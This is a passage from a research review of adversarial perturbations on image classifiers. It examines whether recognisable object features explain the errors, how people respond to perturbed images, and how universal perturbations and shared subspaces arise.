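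The sign step also causes a more general problem, because it makes a value close to zero in the empty water around a shark as large as the values along the shark's outline. The perturbation that fooled the networks is therefore not the picture that people named. Menn and colleagues partly addressed this in 2022, using the CW averages for CIFAR-10. They set every value below 0.8 times the average magnitude to zero and gave the rest a magnitude of 0.03. Accuracy fell from 94 to 20 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when they kept the signs of all the values. Replacing the zeros with random values of ±0.03 brought it to 16 per cent. The stronger values evidently cause most of the drop in accuracy, and Menn and colleagues infer that recognisable information, not noise, fools the networks. But the strongest values in an average tend to be those on which the models agree, and these would be the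 most effective even if no one could recognise a shape in them.

Results from larger groups of source models are ambiguous in the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, optimised one targeted perturbation against up to 64 networks at once, instead of averaging finished perturbations. Success on networks outside the group rose with the logarithm of the group's size, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The perturbations also looked more meaningful as the group grew. We would expect this if meaningful features cause transfer, but also if adding models strengthens whatever they share and the shared part looks meaningful for some other reason.

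Liu and colleagues also found that simply averaging the gradients during the attack worked badly for large groups, because the gradients conflicted and their average shrank towards zero. They conjecture that the gradients of normally trained networks lack meaning and point in random directions. Menn and colleagues think the gradients do contain meaning, but that it is hidden. A weak common component would reconcile the two views. In the example above, averaging 30 gradients would leave only about a fifth of their length, and most of the remaining squared length would still be noise.

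### Perturbing the object or the background

If the recognisable features cause the errors, the part of the perturbation that contains them should cause more errors than the rest. Nobody can say exactly which pixels carry such features, so Menn and colleagues used a generous definition that counts every pixel inside the object's outline. They took the outlines from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which annotators have marked each object's pixels, and Menn redrew 16 of them by hand. The team then applied the sign step to the averaged perturbations and added either the part inside the outline or the part outside it to the photograph.

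Perturbing only the object left the four test networks with 32.2 to 37.0 per cent accuracy, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background left them with 60.6 to 69.0 per cent, even though the background covered more than half of the image (the ratio of object to background was 0.83). When Menn and colleagues repeated the experiment without noisy copies of the photographs, accuracy hardly changed, at 32.9 to 39.2 per cent for the object and 65.0 to 69.8 per cent for the background.

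The gap widened as Menn and colleagues raised the strength, ε, from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. In the version without noisy copies, the object's part eventually brought accuracy down to 11.3 per cent, while the background's part levelled off between 61.4 and 66.9 per cent. They also compared the two at equal areas by growing or shrinking each region a few pixels at a time, and the object's part remained clearly more harmful. Each added percentage point of area reduced accuracy most inside the object. The effect peaked again close to the outline, and additional area further out made little difference.

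The background still contributes to the full attack. With BIM, accuracy was about 32 per cent when only the object was perturbed and 13.2 per cent when the whole image was, so including the background lowered accuracy by another 19 points. That is almost as large as the drop from perturbing the background alone.

Comparing the object with the background divides the perturbation by location, but the question is whether a particular kind of pattern causes the errors. Everything inside the object's outline counts as recognisable, even fine texture that no person could make sense of. The halos that sometimes surround an object count as background, as does the pattern around the daisy whose petals the CW attack left largely untouched. Networks also presumably get most of their evidence for "shark" from the shark's pixels, so many different changes to those pixels could be more harmful than the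 same changes to the water.

Random noise confined to the object would almost certainly not do as well, because noise of ±0.02 across the whole photograph, object included, had no effect. But that is the only noise control Menn and colleagues report for ImageNet, and they confined no other kind of pattern to the object. The important missing test is of a perturbation, also confined to the object, that fools networks but shows no recognisable shape.

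Luo and colleagues came close to this comparison eight years earlier. They computed ordinary perturbations from a single network for ImageNet photographs, then kept only the part inside or outside a box that annotators had drawn around the object. On AlexNet, the part inside the box lowered accuracy about as much as the whole perturbation did, while the part outside left accuracy about 40 points higher. These perturbations had not been averaged to bring out a shape, so the difference between object and background is not specific to the averaged pattern. The comparison is weakened, however, because the attack concentrated its changes on the object, which made the two parts unequal in strength, and because a single-network perturbation may contain a faint shape of its own.

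Attacks that change only a few pixels avoid the second problem, because five pixels are too few to form a picture of a shark. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) compares attacks that change one, three or five pixels, chosen from the whole image, only the object or only the background. The background attacks were much less effective than the others, so position evidently matters a great deal even when the perturbation has no shape.

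This also suggests another explanation for the outlines that Menn and colleagues found when they averaged three-pixel attacks. Each attack keeps the pixels whose change does the most harm, so the average over many attacks is partly a map of where networks are sensitive. If networks are most sensitive to changes on the object, the average will have the object's shape. The colours of the changes, and whether they oppose the photograph's colours, would then be better evidence for masking than the outline.

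An attack designed for the background can also cause errors. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes an attack on the Inception v3 network that changes only pixels outside a box around the object. On a limited set of images, changes too small to notice still produced wrong answers, though the boxes were imperfect and a few of the pixels outside them belonged to the object. Menn and colleagues instead cut their background patterns out of perturbations computed for the whole image, so the plateau above 60 per cent shows the limits of those patterns rather than of background attacks in general.

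Luo and colleagues' explanation would fit the plateau. Many units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive. Where the network recognises an object, more of the units are active, and small changes pass through them almost linearly. Elsewhere the response may be non-linear, so strengthening the same perturbation need not keep lowering the score. If so, the network responds differently to the background and the object, and Menn and colleagues would have seen a gap like theirs even if the pattern on the object had been unrecognisable.

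### Agreement between attack algorithms

Menn and colleagues reasoned that the important features of an object should not depend on the attack, so different algorithms should produce similar perturbations once averaging has removed the noise. For each of the 200 photographs, they computed the cosine similarity between the perturbations from BIM, CW and DeepFool, using only the pixels inside the object's outline. They then averaged the similarities over all the photographs.

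| Perturbations compared | Range of mean cosine similarities |
|---|---|
| One network (ResNet-50) | 0.13–0.31 |
| Average over 270 networks, no noisy copies | 0.40–0.58 |
| Average over 270 networks, ten noisy copies each | 0.43–0.64 |

The rise is substantial and matches the prediction. It is also good evidence that much of the disagreement between attacks on a single network is noise that averaging can remove. Menn makes the bolder inference that some function might turn a photograph directly into its averaged perturbation.

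All three algorithms, though, attacked the same 270 networks using those networks' gradients. Anything the gradients have in common, including the effects of convolution and of large families of related architectures, will therefore appear in all three averages. Even the single-model perturbations agree more than thirty times better than unrelated noise over the same area would. In the linear case, two attacks with different size limits reach a cosine of about 0.8 simply because they follow the same weights. A shared gradient could therefore produce values between 0.43 and 0.64.

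A more informative test would split the 270 networks in half and average BIM perturbations over one half and CW perturbations over the other, so that the peculiarities of individual networks could not contribute to the agreement. Comparing BIM with BIM across the two halves would show how much agreement to expect when the algorithm stays the same. Comparing the averages for two unrelated photographs would reveal patterns, such as checkerboards, that appear whatever the image contains. Menn and colleagues report none of these comparisons. They also give no similarities for the background, so we can't tell whether the attacks agree more on the object than elsewhere.

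Two averaged perturbations with a cosine of 0.64 can also differ a lot. The square of the cosine is the fraction of one perturbation's squared length that lies along the other, which is 41 per cent at 0.64 and 18 per cent at 0.43. Most of each average is specific to its algorithm, or is noise that 2,700 perturbations were too few to remove. At least some of the difference is systematic, since the system in *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* can distinguish the attacks.

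### Controls that would separate content from cause

Menn and colleagues' four results would be much the same if the visible shape were only a by-product of the attacks. This could happen if networks share a sensitivity to certain fine textures that people hardly notice, and these textures matter only where they occur on the object. Attacks would alter the textures there, so the averages would trace the object's outline. People could then name the object, the averages would transfer to other networks, the part of the pattern on the object would cause most of the errors, and the attacks would resemble one another. Testing this explanation against theirs requires varying the recognisable content and the strength of the attack independently.

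The most direct test is to subtract a faint copy of the object from the photograph. One would remove the object's average colour, reverse the sign of what remains, and apply the same sign step with ε = 0.02 inside the outline. The resulting perturbation has the same size as the object's part of an averaged perturbation and is at least as recognisable, but it is made without any network. If accuracy fell to near the 32 to 37 per cent that Menn and colleagues measured, masking in the plain sense would be enough to explain the errors. If accuracy stayed near 80 per cent, the harm would have to come from details that the networks added to the average. This procedure would also be the simplest candidate for the function that Menn has in mind.

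Menn and colleagues did not run this control. In their clearest demonstration, DenseNet-121 classified a photograph of a tree frog correctly with 87.5 per cent confidence. After they subtracted the frog-shaped pattern, it classified the image as an African chameleon with 81.0 per cent confidence. This resembles the control, but they subtracted the average of many networks' perturbations, including any invisible detail it contained, rather than a faint photograph of a frog. Networks usually tolerate a small loss of contrast, so subtracting a plain copy would probably have much less effect, though the sign step makes this harder to predict because it turns smooth shading into abrupt steps.

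Another control would separate the average's broad shape from its fine detail. Blurring the average keeps the broad shape, and subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the fine detail. After scaling both parts to the same L2 size, one could add each to the photographs to test the networks, and ask people to name the object in each part. If people recognised the blurred part but only the fine part fooled the networks, being recognisable to people would not be enough to cause errors. Menn and colleagues' removal of weak values does not separate the broad shape from the fine detail, because both can have large values.

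One could also exchange patterns between photographs. Cutting the object's part of one shark's averaged pattern to the outline of a second shark would test whether the pattern has to fit the particular animal. Placing a pattern from a teapot in the same outline would test whether it has to come from a shark. The teapot test is the most important control for the comparison of object and background, because it changes only the pattern's content and keeps its location the same. Menn and colleagues did not report such an exchange either.

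Measurements inside a network could also help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, found that perturbations increase the activity of some units and reduce that of others. This earlier finding parallels generation and masking, but at the level of units. If masking works through visible features, an averaged perturbation for a cock should reduce the activity of units that respond to the bird's crest, and restoring that activity should restore the correct answer.

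The controls that Menn and colleagues did run rule out the noise added to the photographs, the size of the change and the number of pixels it covers as simpler explanations. By 2023 they had also moderated their claim, writing that recognisable features "play an important role" and that the findings "do not rule out other factors".

Menn's thesis lists some of these factors, including high-frequency patterns and universal perturbations. Universal perturbations are particularly hard to explain, because photographs of sharks, teapots and daisies share no recognisable features that a single pattern could mask. Menn admits that the hypothesis cannot explain this, and guesses that such perturbations disturb the simple stripe and curve detectors in a network's early layers, which the network needs to recognise any object.

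## Whether people respond to perturbations at their original strength

Most people could name the object in Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations, but they saw the pattern at full contrast and without the photograph. In an attack, the pattern is faint and is added to a picture that people recognise at once. People may well recognise the amplified pattern and still be unaffected by it at its original strength.

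People asked to label a perturbed photograph nearly always name the object in it, so their labels tell us little about whether the perturbation affects them. Experimenters have therefore shown the photographs so briefly that people make mistakes even without a perturbation, or asked people to make choices that they can't make just by recognizing the object.

### Brief displays and flipped perturbations

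Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast noise patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image, for example as "cat" or "dog". The brief display leaves the brain little time for feedback between visual areas, a process the attacked networks lack.

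Elsayed and colleagues used ten ImageNet networks together to compute each perturbation, which targeted the opposite class in the pair. They gave the networks an extra first layer that simulates the retina by blurring the image more with distance from the centre of gaze, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail too fine for a viewer to see. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. A change of this size is visible, but a person with unlimited time would generally still give the original label.

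A drop in accuracy would mean little by itself, because almost any visible pattern makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise. The right control is an equally strong and equally coarse pattern that doesn't fit the picture. Elsayed and colleagues made one by turning each perturbation upside down before adding it. The flip preserves the perturbation's strength, colours and mix of coarse and fine detail, but a change that followed the edge of a cat's ear might now fall on the carpet. On two test networks, the upright perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the images, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers. Scrambling the pixels would be a weaker control, since it breaks lines and patches into fine grain that the eye partly blurs away.

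People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, although the difference was only marginally significant for spiders and snakes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the same experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points.

Flipping a perturbation does not control for which details it hides. If an attack concentrates its strongest changes on the object, the upright pattern may hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped one hides part of the floor. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cat and dog images for as long as they liked, the error rate was still 13.5 per cent with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent with flipped ones. They accept that hidden details may explain some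 of the original effect.

Elsayed and colleagues included a condition that largely avoids this problem, in which neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't favour either animal, yet people chose the target class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40 levels, and the bias was significant only among the quicker responses.

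### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) set no time limit. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the machine's label for each one. Five of the eight experiments used fooling images, which are not made from photographs. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people chose the machine's label 74 per cent of the time. When they had 48 labels to choose from, about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

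That last figure overstates the agreement, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* A participant needed to match only two of the 48 labels to count as beating chance, and by this measure even a blindfolded group would have scored about 45 per cent. The mean agreement was 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half the images. Dujmović and colleagues also calculated the means for the three experiments that used perturbed pictures of real objects or digits:

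| Pictures | Mean agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered 3D objects with an altered surface texture | 60% | 50% |

In their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with the network depended heavily on the answer options. For one fooling image, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can also contain a glowing curve. Over ten such images, agreement was 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 49.8 per cent when the alternatives were chosen at random. Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network well above chance on the images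 that other participants had rated most typical, and below chance on those rated least typical. The network was more than 99 per cent confident about both sets.

People scored low with competing labels partly because Dujmović and colleagues picked alternatives that resembled the image. But the network could choose from all of those labels too, and it still chose "volcano" with near certainty. People evidently got a rough idea from the image, enough to rule out a bagel but not a table lamp.

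The guessing task is also a poor test of faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone's patches and textures were plainly visible, and participants could work out the target from a colour or a curve even if the picture didn't look like it to them. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the target when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, and suggested that limited eyesight might be why. Dujmović and colleagues object that eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also fail on changes of colour or pose that anyone can see. That is a fair reply about vision in general, but it doesn't settle whether people are affected by small changes they can barely detect.

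### Unhurried choices between two versions of a photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by showing participants two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asking which looked more like a member of some class, such as a cat. Both versions contain the same object, so the object can't determine the answer, and even a very weak influence can show up over many trials. The perturbations were generated using six networks together, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

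| The two versions | People chose the version that the perturbation favoured | Other possible reasons for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% | One version looks sharper |
| An image perturbed towards "cat", and the same image with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55–57% | One version looks more distorted |
| An image perturbed towards "cat", and the same image perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% | People interpret the question differently |

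The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over all classes and budgets. Flipping the perturbation from left to right is a stricter control than flipping it upside down, because the two sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. It may hide part of the effect, since a patch of fur still looks like fur when mirrored. However, the unflipped perturbations distorted the picture more noticeably, so Veerabadran and colleagues ran a further experiment, which indicated that people weren't choosing pictures by how distorted they looked.

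The comparison of "cat" with "truck" is the most convincing of the three. Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others, and their choices from the same pairs changed with the question. Sharpness or distortion alone could not produce this change. The bias was detectable even at a budget of 2 levels, where people chose in the expected direction 52 per cent of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3 per cent of the time.

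A bias above chance shows that people and networks share some sensitivity. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistical regularities of natural images, which both have learned. But the bias does not show that the shared sensitivity accounts for the network's error. A result of 52 per cent could occur because people respond weakly to everything in the perturbation that affects the network, or because they respond only to a small part of it while the network's answer depends mostly on the rest.

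One might try to separate these possibilities by checking whether the images that sway people most also sway networks most. Veerabadran and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.29 between the effects on people and on networks. However, each pair of images received only about 24 judgements, so its score has a sampling error of about ten percentage points, which is larger than the average bias. A close relationship could therefore look weak in these data.

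Their perturbations also differ somewhat from those of an ordinary attack. Besides using several networks, Veerabadran and colleagues optimised each perturbation to keep working when the image is rotated, shifted or resized, because participants would sit at different distances from different screens. This probably favours larger and more recognisable structures. Adding the simulated retina, however, did not reliably increase the bias.

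### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The choice of source model can matter far more than any of these details. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and versions of it that they had trained adversarially. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 size of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 levels. Gaziv and colleagues note that attack studies typically use sizes of 3 or less, and that two unrelated photographs are about 130 apart.

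At a size of 30, perturbations from the best adversarially trained network led people to choose a different animal from the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had very little effect on people and didn't steer them towards the target. Size alone doesn't explain the effect. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that random noise of size 30 raised people's error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

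The ordinary network's perturbations are the most direct evidence on whether shared sensitivity explains the errors. They fooled both their source model and a second ordinary ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights, but people hardly responded to them. Networks can therefore share a weakness that has almost no effect on human judgement. This doesn't contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, since a nine-way choice would probably miss a bias of two percentage points.

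Adversarial training presumably makes the difference because it teaches the network to ignore patterns that a small change can reverse. An attack on such a network then has to alter larger features, which people also use. People may not be fooled by these attacks, since "bird" may be a reasonable answer if an attack adds enough of a bird to a picture of a dog. With perturbations of size 20, the effect persisted when people had 800 milliseconds to look, so a short display wasn't the only cause. People's answers still changed as often as a similarly trained network's only when the perturbations were about twice as large.

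Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (*L-WISE*, 2024) reversed the experiment by using an adversarially trained network to push photographs towards their correct class. People then recognised 16 kinds of animal more accurately, and the improvement grew with the size of the perturbation. Standard adjustments to lighting and contrast did not improve accuracy, even though they changed the pixels more. This rules out the objection that perturbations affect people only by spoiling the picture, at least for networks of this kind.

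There is less evidence on whether combining source models has a similar effect. Elsayed and colleagues illustrated it with a single image of a cat, which looked less and less like the target dog class as they reduced the number of source networks from ten to one, but they did not test this on participants. Dujmović and colleagues found that fooling images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed were no easier for people to interpret when the alternative labels were competitive. However, they selected these images afterwards rather than optimising them on all ten networks.

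The network's architecture may also affect people's responses. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks with those from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. People who saw both versions of a picture judged the self-attention version more like the target about 61 per cent of the time. Its perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. However, both versions had the same target, so reversing the question could not rule out a general preference for visible structure.

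*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test in which an audience saw two images changed by an attack with a budget of 8 levels. The attack targeted a classifier that combines its own predictions at several image resolutions. Like the classifier, most people took a perturbed house for a road and a perturbed sea for a mountain. The effect is striking for so small a budget, but the test used only two images, and people chose from a short list of answers.

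### Where robust networks and people disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks see much as people do. They optimised images to make two such networks confidently disagree, and then asked sixty people to choose between the networks' labels, with no time limit. They found the images by searching the outputs of an image generator rather than by perturbing photographs, so the results bear on the networks' categories, not on small perturbations.

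Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50 per cent, because whenever two networks give opposite answers, a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The small spread between the networks is more informative, because a network with human-like categories could have scored about 86 per cent.

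Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the images, so their agreement with people was not fixed in advance. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often.

A generator can also make a network's influence on people look stronger than it is. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a generator trained on natural pictures, to make images near the boundary between two of a network's classes. These images shift people's judgements, but because the generator keeps them natural-looking, some of the features that sway people may come from the generator rather than the network. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations avoid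 this ambiguity because they came from the classifier's gradient alone.

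## Finding directions that many images or models share

Averaging the perturbations that different models produce for one image shows what those perturbations have in common. Averaging is a poor way to compare one model's perturbations for many images, because the same pattern can appear with opposite signs and cancel. For example, the perturbations of a two-class linear classifier are identical up to sign, yet they can average to zero. Researchers have therefore looked for shared directions, treating a pattern and its negative as the same direction.

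### Decomposing the perturbations of many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, took n images and computed for each the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the network's answer. This perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it records which way the boundary faces near that image. They then divided each perturbation by its length, so that images far from the boundary would not dominate, and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix:

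N = [ r(x₁)/|r(x₁)|, r(x₂)/|r(x₂)|, …, r(xₙ)/|r(xₙ)| ]

A singular value decomposition of N first finds the direction along which the columns' components have the largest sum of squares. The square root of that sum is the first singular value. Each later direction maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and gives the next singular value in the same way. Because every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values add up to n, the number of columns.

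For a two-class linear model, every column is w/|w| or its negative, so the matrix has rank one. Its first singular value is √n and the others are zero. If the columns were instead 1,000 unrelated random unit vectors in 150,528 dimensions, they would be nearly perpendicular, and the singular values would all lie between about 0.92 and 1.08. If a common pattern, with either sign, made up 1 per cent of each vector's squared length, the first singular value would rise to about 3.3. The decomposition can therefore detect a component too weak to notice when comparing two perturbations.

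A linear model with L classes has slightly more varied perturbations. Each one follows the difference between two classes' weights, and all these differences lie in a space of L − 1 dimensions. For ImageNet's thousand classes, that is 999 dimensions out of 150,528, so we would expect the perturbations to have fairly low rank even if the network had no structure beyond its list of classes.

For CaffeNet, an ImageNet network similar to AlexNet, the singular values of N fell much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that most of the perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

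Random vectors are a weak baseline, though, because their neighbouring values are unrelated. A convolutional network's gradients may contain smooth patches or checkerboards, and the singular values of any collection of such patterns fall quickly. One could shift each perturbation by a random distance before stacking them, which would keep its texture but break its alignment with the others. If the singular values still fell just as quickly, texture would explain most of the low rank.

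### One perturbation for most images

If the boundaries near many images face similar directions, a single pattern should push many images across them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built such a universal perturbation, v, with an algorithm that starts at v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. For each image x, if x + v still gets the original label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that reaches the boundary, and adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v fools the desired share of images.

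"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 training images, ten per class, and an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The perturbations changed the predicted labels of 78 to 94 per cent of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. The rates on the training images were almost the same, so the perturbations were not specific to those images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images.

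The perturbations also transferred. Each row of the table gives the fooling rates for a perturbation computed from one source model.

| Source model | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 72% | 48% | 42% | 42% | 47% |
| CaffeNet | 74% | 93% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 48% |
| GoogLeNet | 46% | 44% | 79% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 63% | 56% | 57% | 78% | 73% | 63% |
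| VGG-19 | 64% | 57% | 54% | 74% | 78% | 58% |
| ResNet-152 | 46% | 46% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 84% |

Even the lowest rate, 39 per cent, is well above what random noise achieves. Between different networks, the rates are highest for the pairs with the most similar designs, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and VGG-F with CaffeNet. All the networks learned from the same dataset, so part of what they share seems to depend on architecture.

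Some wrong labels were more common than others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from class i to class j whenever the universal perturbation made the network label most images of class i as class j. For GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in a group led to one label. The algorithm did not target these dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

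Menn admits that masking can't explain universal perturbations. Generation might explain them, since a pattern that resembles a few dominant classes could work on almost any photograph. But the dominant labels could also be defaults, like the "doormat" that VGG-16 gives to random noise, and then the pattern needn't resemble anything.

### Many different universal perturbations

To test whether the shared subspace explains universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors of N and added it to images they had not used in the decomposition. The table compares this vector with two other perturbations tested on CaffeNet. All three have an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 4 per cent of the norm of a typical image.

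| Perturbation | Images fooled |
|---|---|
| Random vector | 10% |
| Random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors | 38% |
| Universal perturbation from the algorithm | 85% |

The middle result is stronger than it may look, because a random vector points away from the nearest boundary as often as towards it. If the boundaries were flat and there were only two classes, a random vector could fool at most about half the images, however well the subspace matched the boundaries. The algorithm does better because it chooses a direction within the subspace instead of taking one at random. Adding up the individual perturbations of many images worked much less well than the algorithm, perhaps because many of the perturbations cancelled out.

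A network can have many different universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, their algorithm found different ones for the same network. Five of them for GoogLeNet looked alike, but no two had a cosine above 0.1. A cosine of 0.1 would be more than thirty times the typical value for unrelated vectors in the full image space, but it is about typical for two random vectors in a space of 100 dimensions. The perturbations therefore behave like different draws from a shared subspace with a hundred or more dimensions, rather than imperfect copies of one pattern.

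A defence that blocks a few universal perturbations should leave others available. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes on data that included ten universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76 per cent of images, down from 94 per cent. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

### Curved decision boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues followed up in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) by asking what shape the boundaries must have for small universal perturbations to exist. They first assumed flat boundaries, all at the same distance from their images, whose perpendiculars lie in an m-dimensional space. They proved that this space then contains a perturbation of length proportional to √m such that, for most images, either adding or subtracting it fools the classifier. Random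 noise would need a length proportional to √d, where d is the number of values in the image.

For a linear model with a thousand classes, the formula guarantees an 80 per cent fooling rate with a perturbation about 260 times the distance to the boundary. CaffeNet's universal perturbation reached 85 per cent at roughly 39 times the typical distance. In deep networks, the perpendiculars to the boundaries usually span more dimensions than there are classes, which weakens the guarantee further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully explain the vulnerability. However, a loose guarantee does not rule out that explanation, because universal perturbations might exist that are much smaller than the theorem guarantees.

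If a boundary is curved, an image can also cross it by moving sideways. Suppose an image lies 1 unit from a flat boundary. Moving parallel to the boundary never crosses it. If the boundary instead bends around the image as a circle of radius 5, the image is 4 units from the centre, and moving 3 units sideways in either direction reaches the circle, because 4² + 3² = 5². Many images could therefore be vulnerable to the same sideways step even if their nearest boundaries faced different ways, and a single vector could fool far more than half of them.

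Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions in LeNet, a small network, using 100 images from CIFAR-10. They computed how the boundary curves near each image, averaged the curvature over the images, and took the directions in which the average was largest. Random vectors from the space spanned by these directions fooled LeNet on nearly 85 per cent of new images, at a fifth of the size that random noise would need to fool most of them. This was about as good as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the span of the perpendiculars to the boundary did worse. This is better evidence that curvature matters than the weakness of the guarantee for flat boundaries.

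The earlier algorithm did not use curvature, but its universal perturbations for LeNet and CaffeNet also lay along directions in which the boundary was strongly curved. In random directions the boundary was nearly flat. Different networks also shared some of the curved directions. The subspaces for LeNet and NiN, another CIFAR-10 network, had several directions almost in common, and directions computed from CaffeNet were mostly curved the same way for VGG-16. The test of random vectors used a small network on a ten-class problem, so the difference between its 85 per cent and the 38 per cent for CaffeNet cannot be attributed to the choice of subspace alone.

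### Sensitive directions in the early layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations by looking for a pattern that changes the output of one hidden layer as much as possible. Their method doesn't use the decision boundary or the network's answers. For a small perturbation ε, the change in layer i is approximately J(x)ε, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output of the layer changes with each pixel value. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 images and searched for the ε of fixed L-infinity size that makes the combined change largest. If they had measured both ε and the change by Euclidean length, the answer would have been the first singular vector of the stacked matrix, and their method generalises this to other measures of size.

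When each pixel could change by at most 10 brightness levels, the best patterns that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from each network fooled VGG-19 on 60 per cent of the ImageNet validation images, VGG-16 on 52 per cent and ResNet-50 on 44 per cent. A pattern computed from only 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56 per cent. The best VGG-19 pattern also fooled VGG-16 on 60 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 47 per cent, more than the patterns computed from those two networks.

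Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than layers near the output, and the patterns contained many edge-like lines. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all such networks learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of false edges disturbs any of them. This fits Menn's guess that universal perturbations disrupt detectors of simple stripes and curves. It also means that nearly all images and several networks can share a pattern that is unrelated to any class. The same search on untrained networks would show how much of the pattern comes from training and how much from the design of convolutional layers.

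Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why methods based on singular vectors work, for classifiers with two classes. A subspace V is useful to an attacker if the network's gradient has a substantial part in V for most images. The margin also matters. It is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient, which is roughly the distance to the boundary. If the gradients change slowly enough around each image, the share of images that an attacker can fool by moving a distance ε within V is at least about

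The quantity is the share of images with a margin below a constant times ε, minus the share of images whose gradients are too weak or have too small a component in V.

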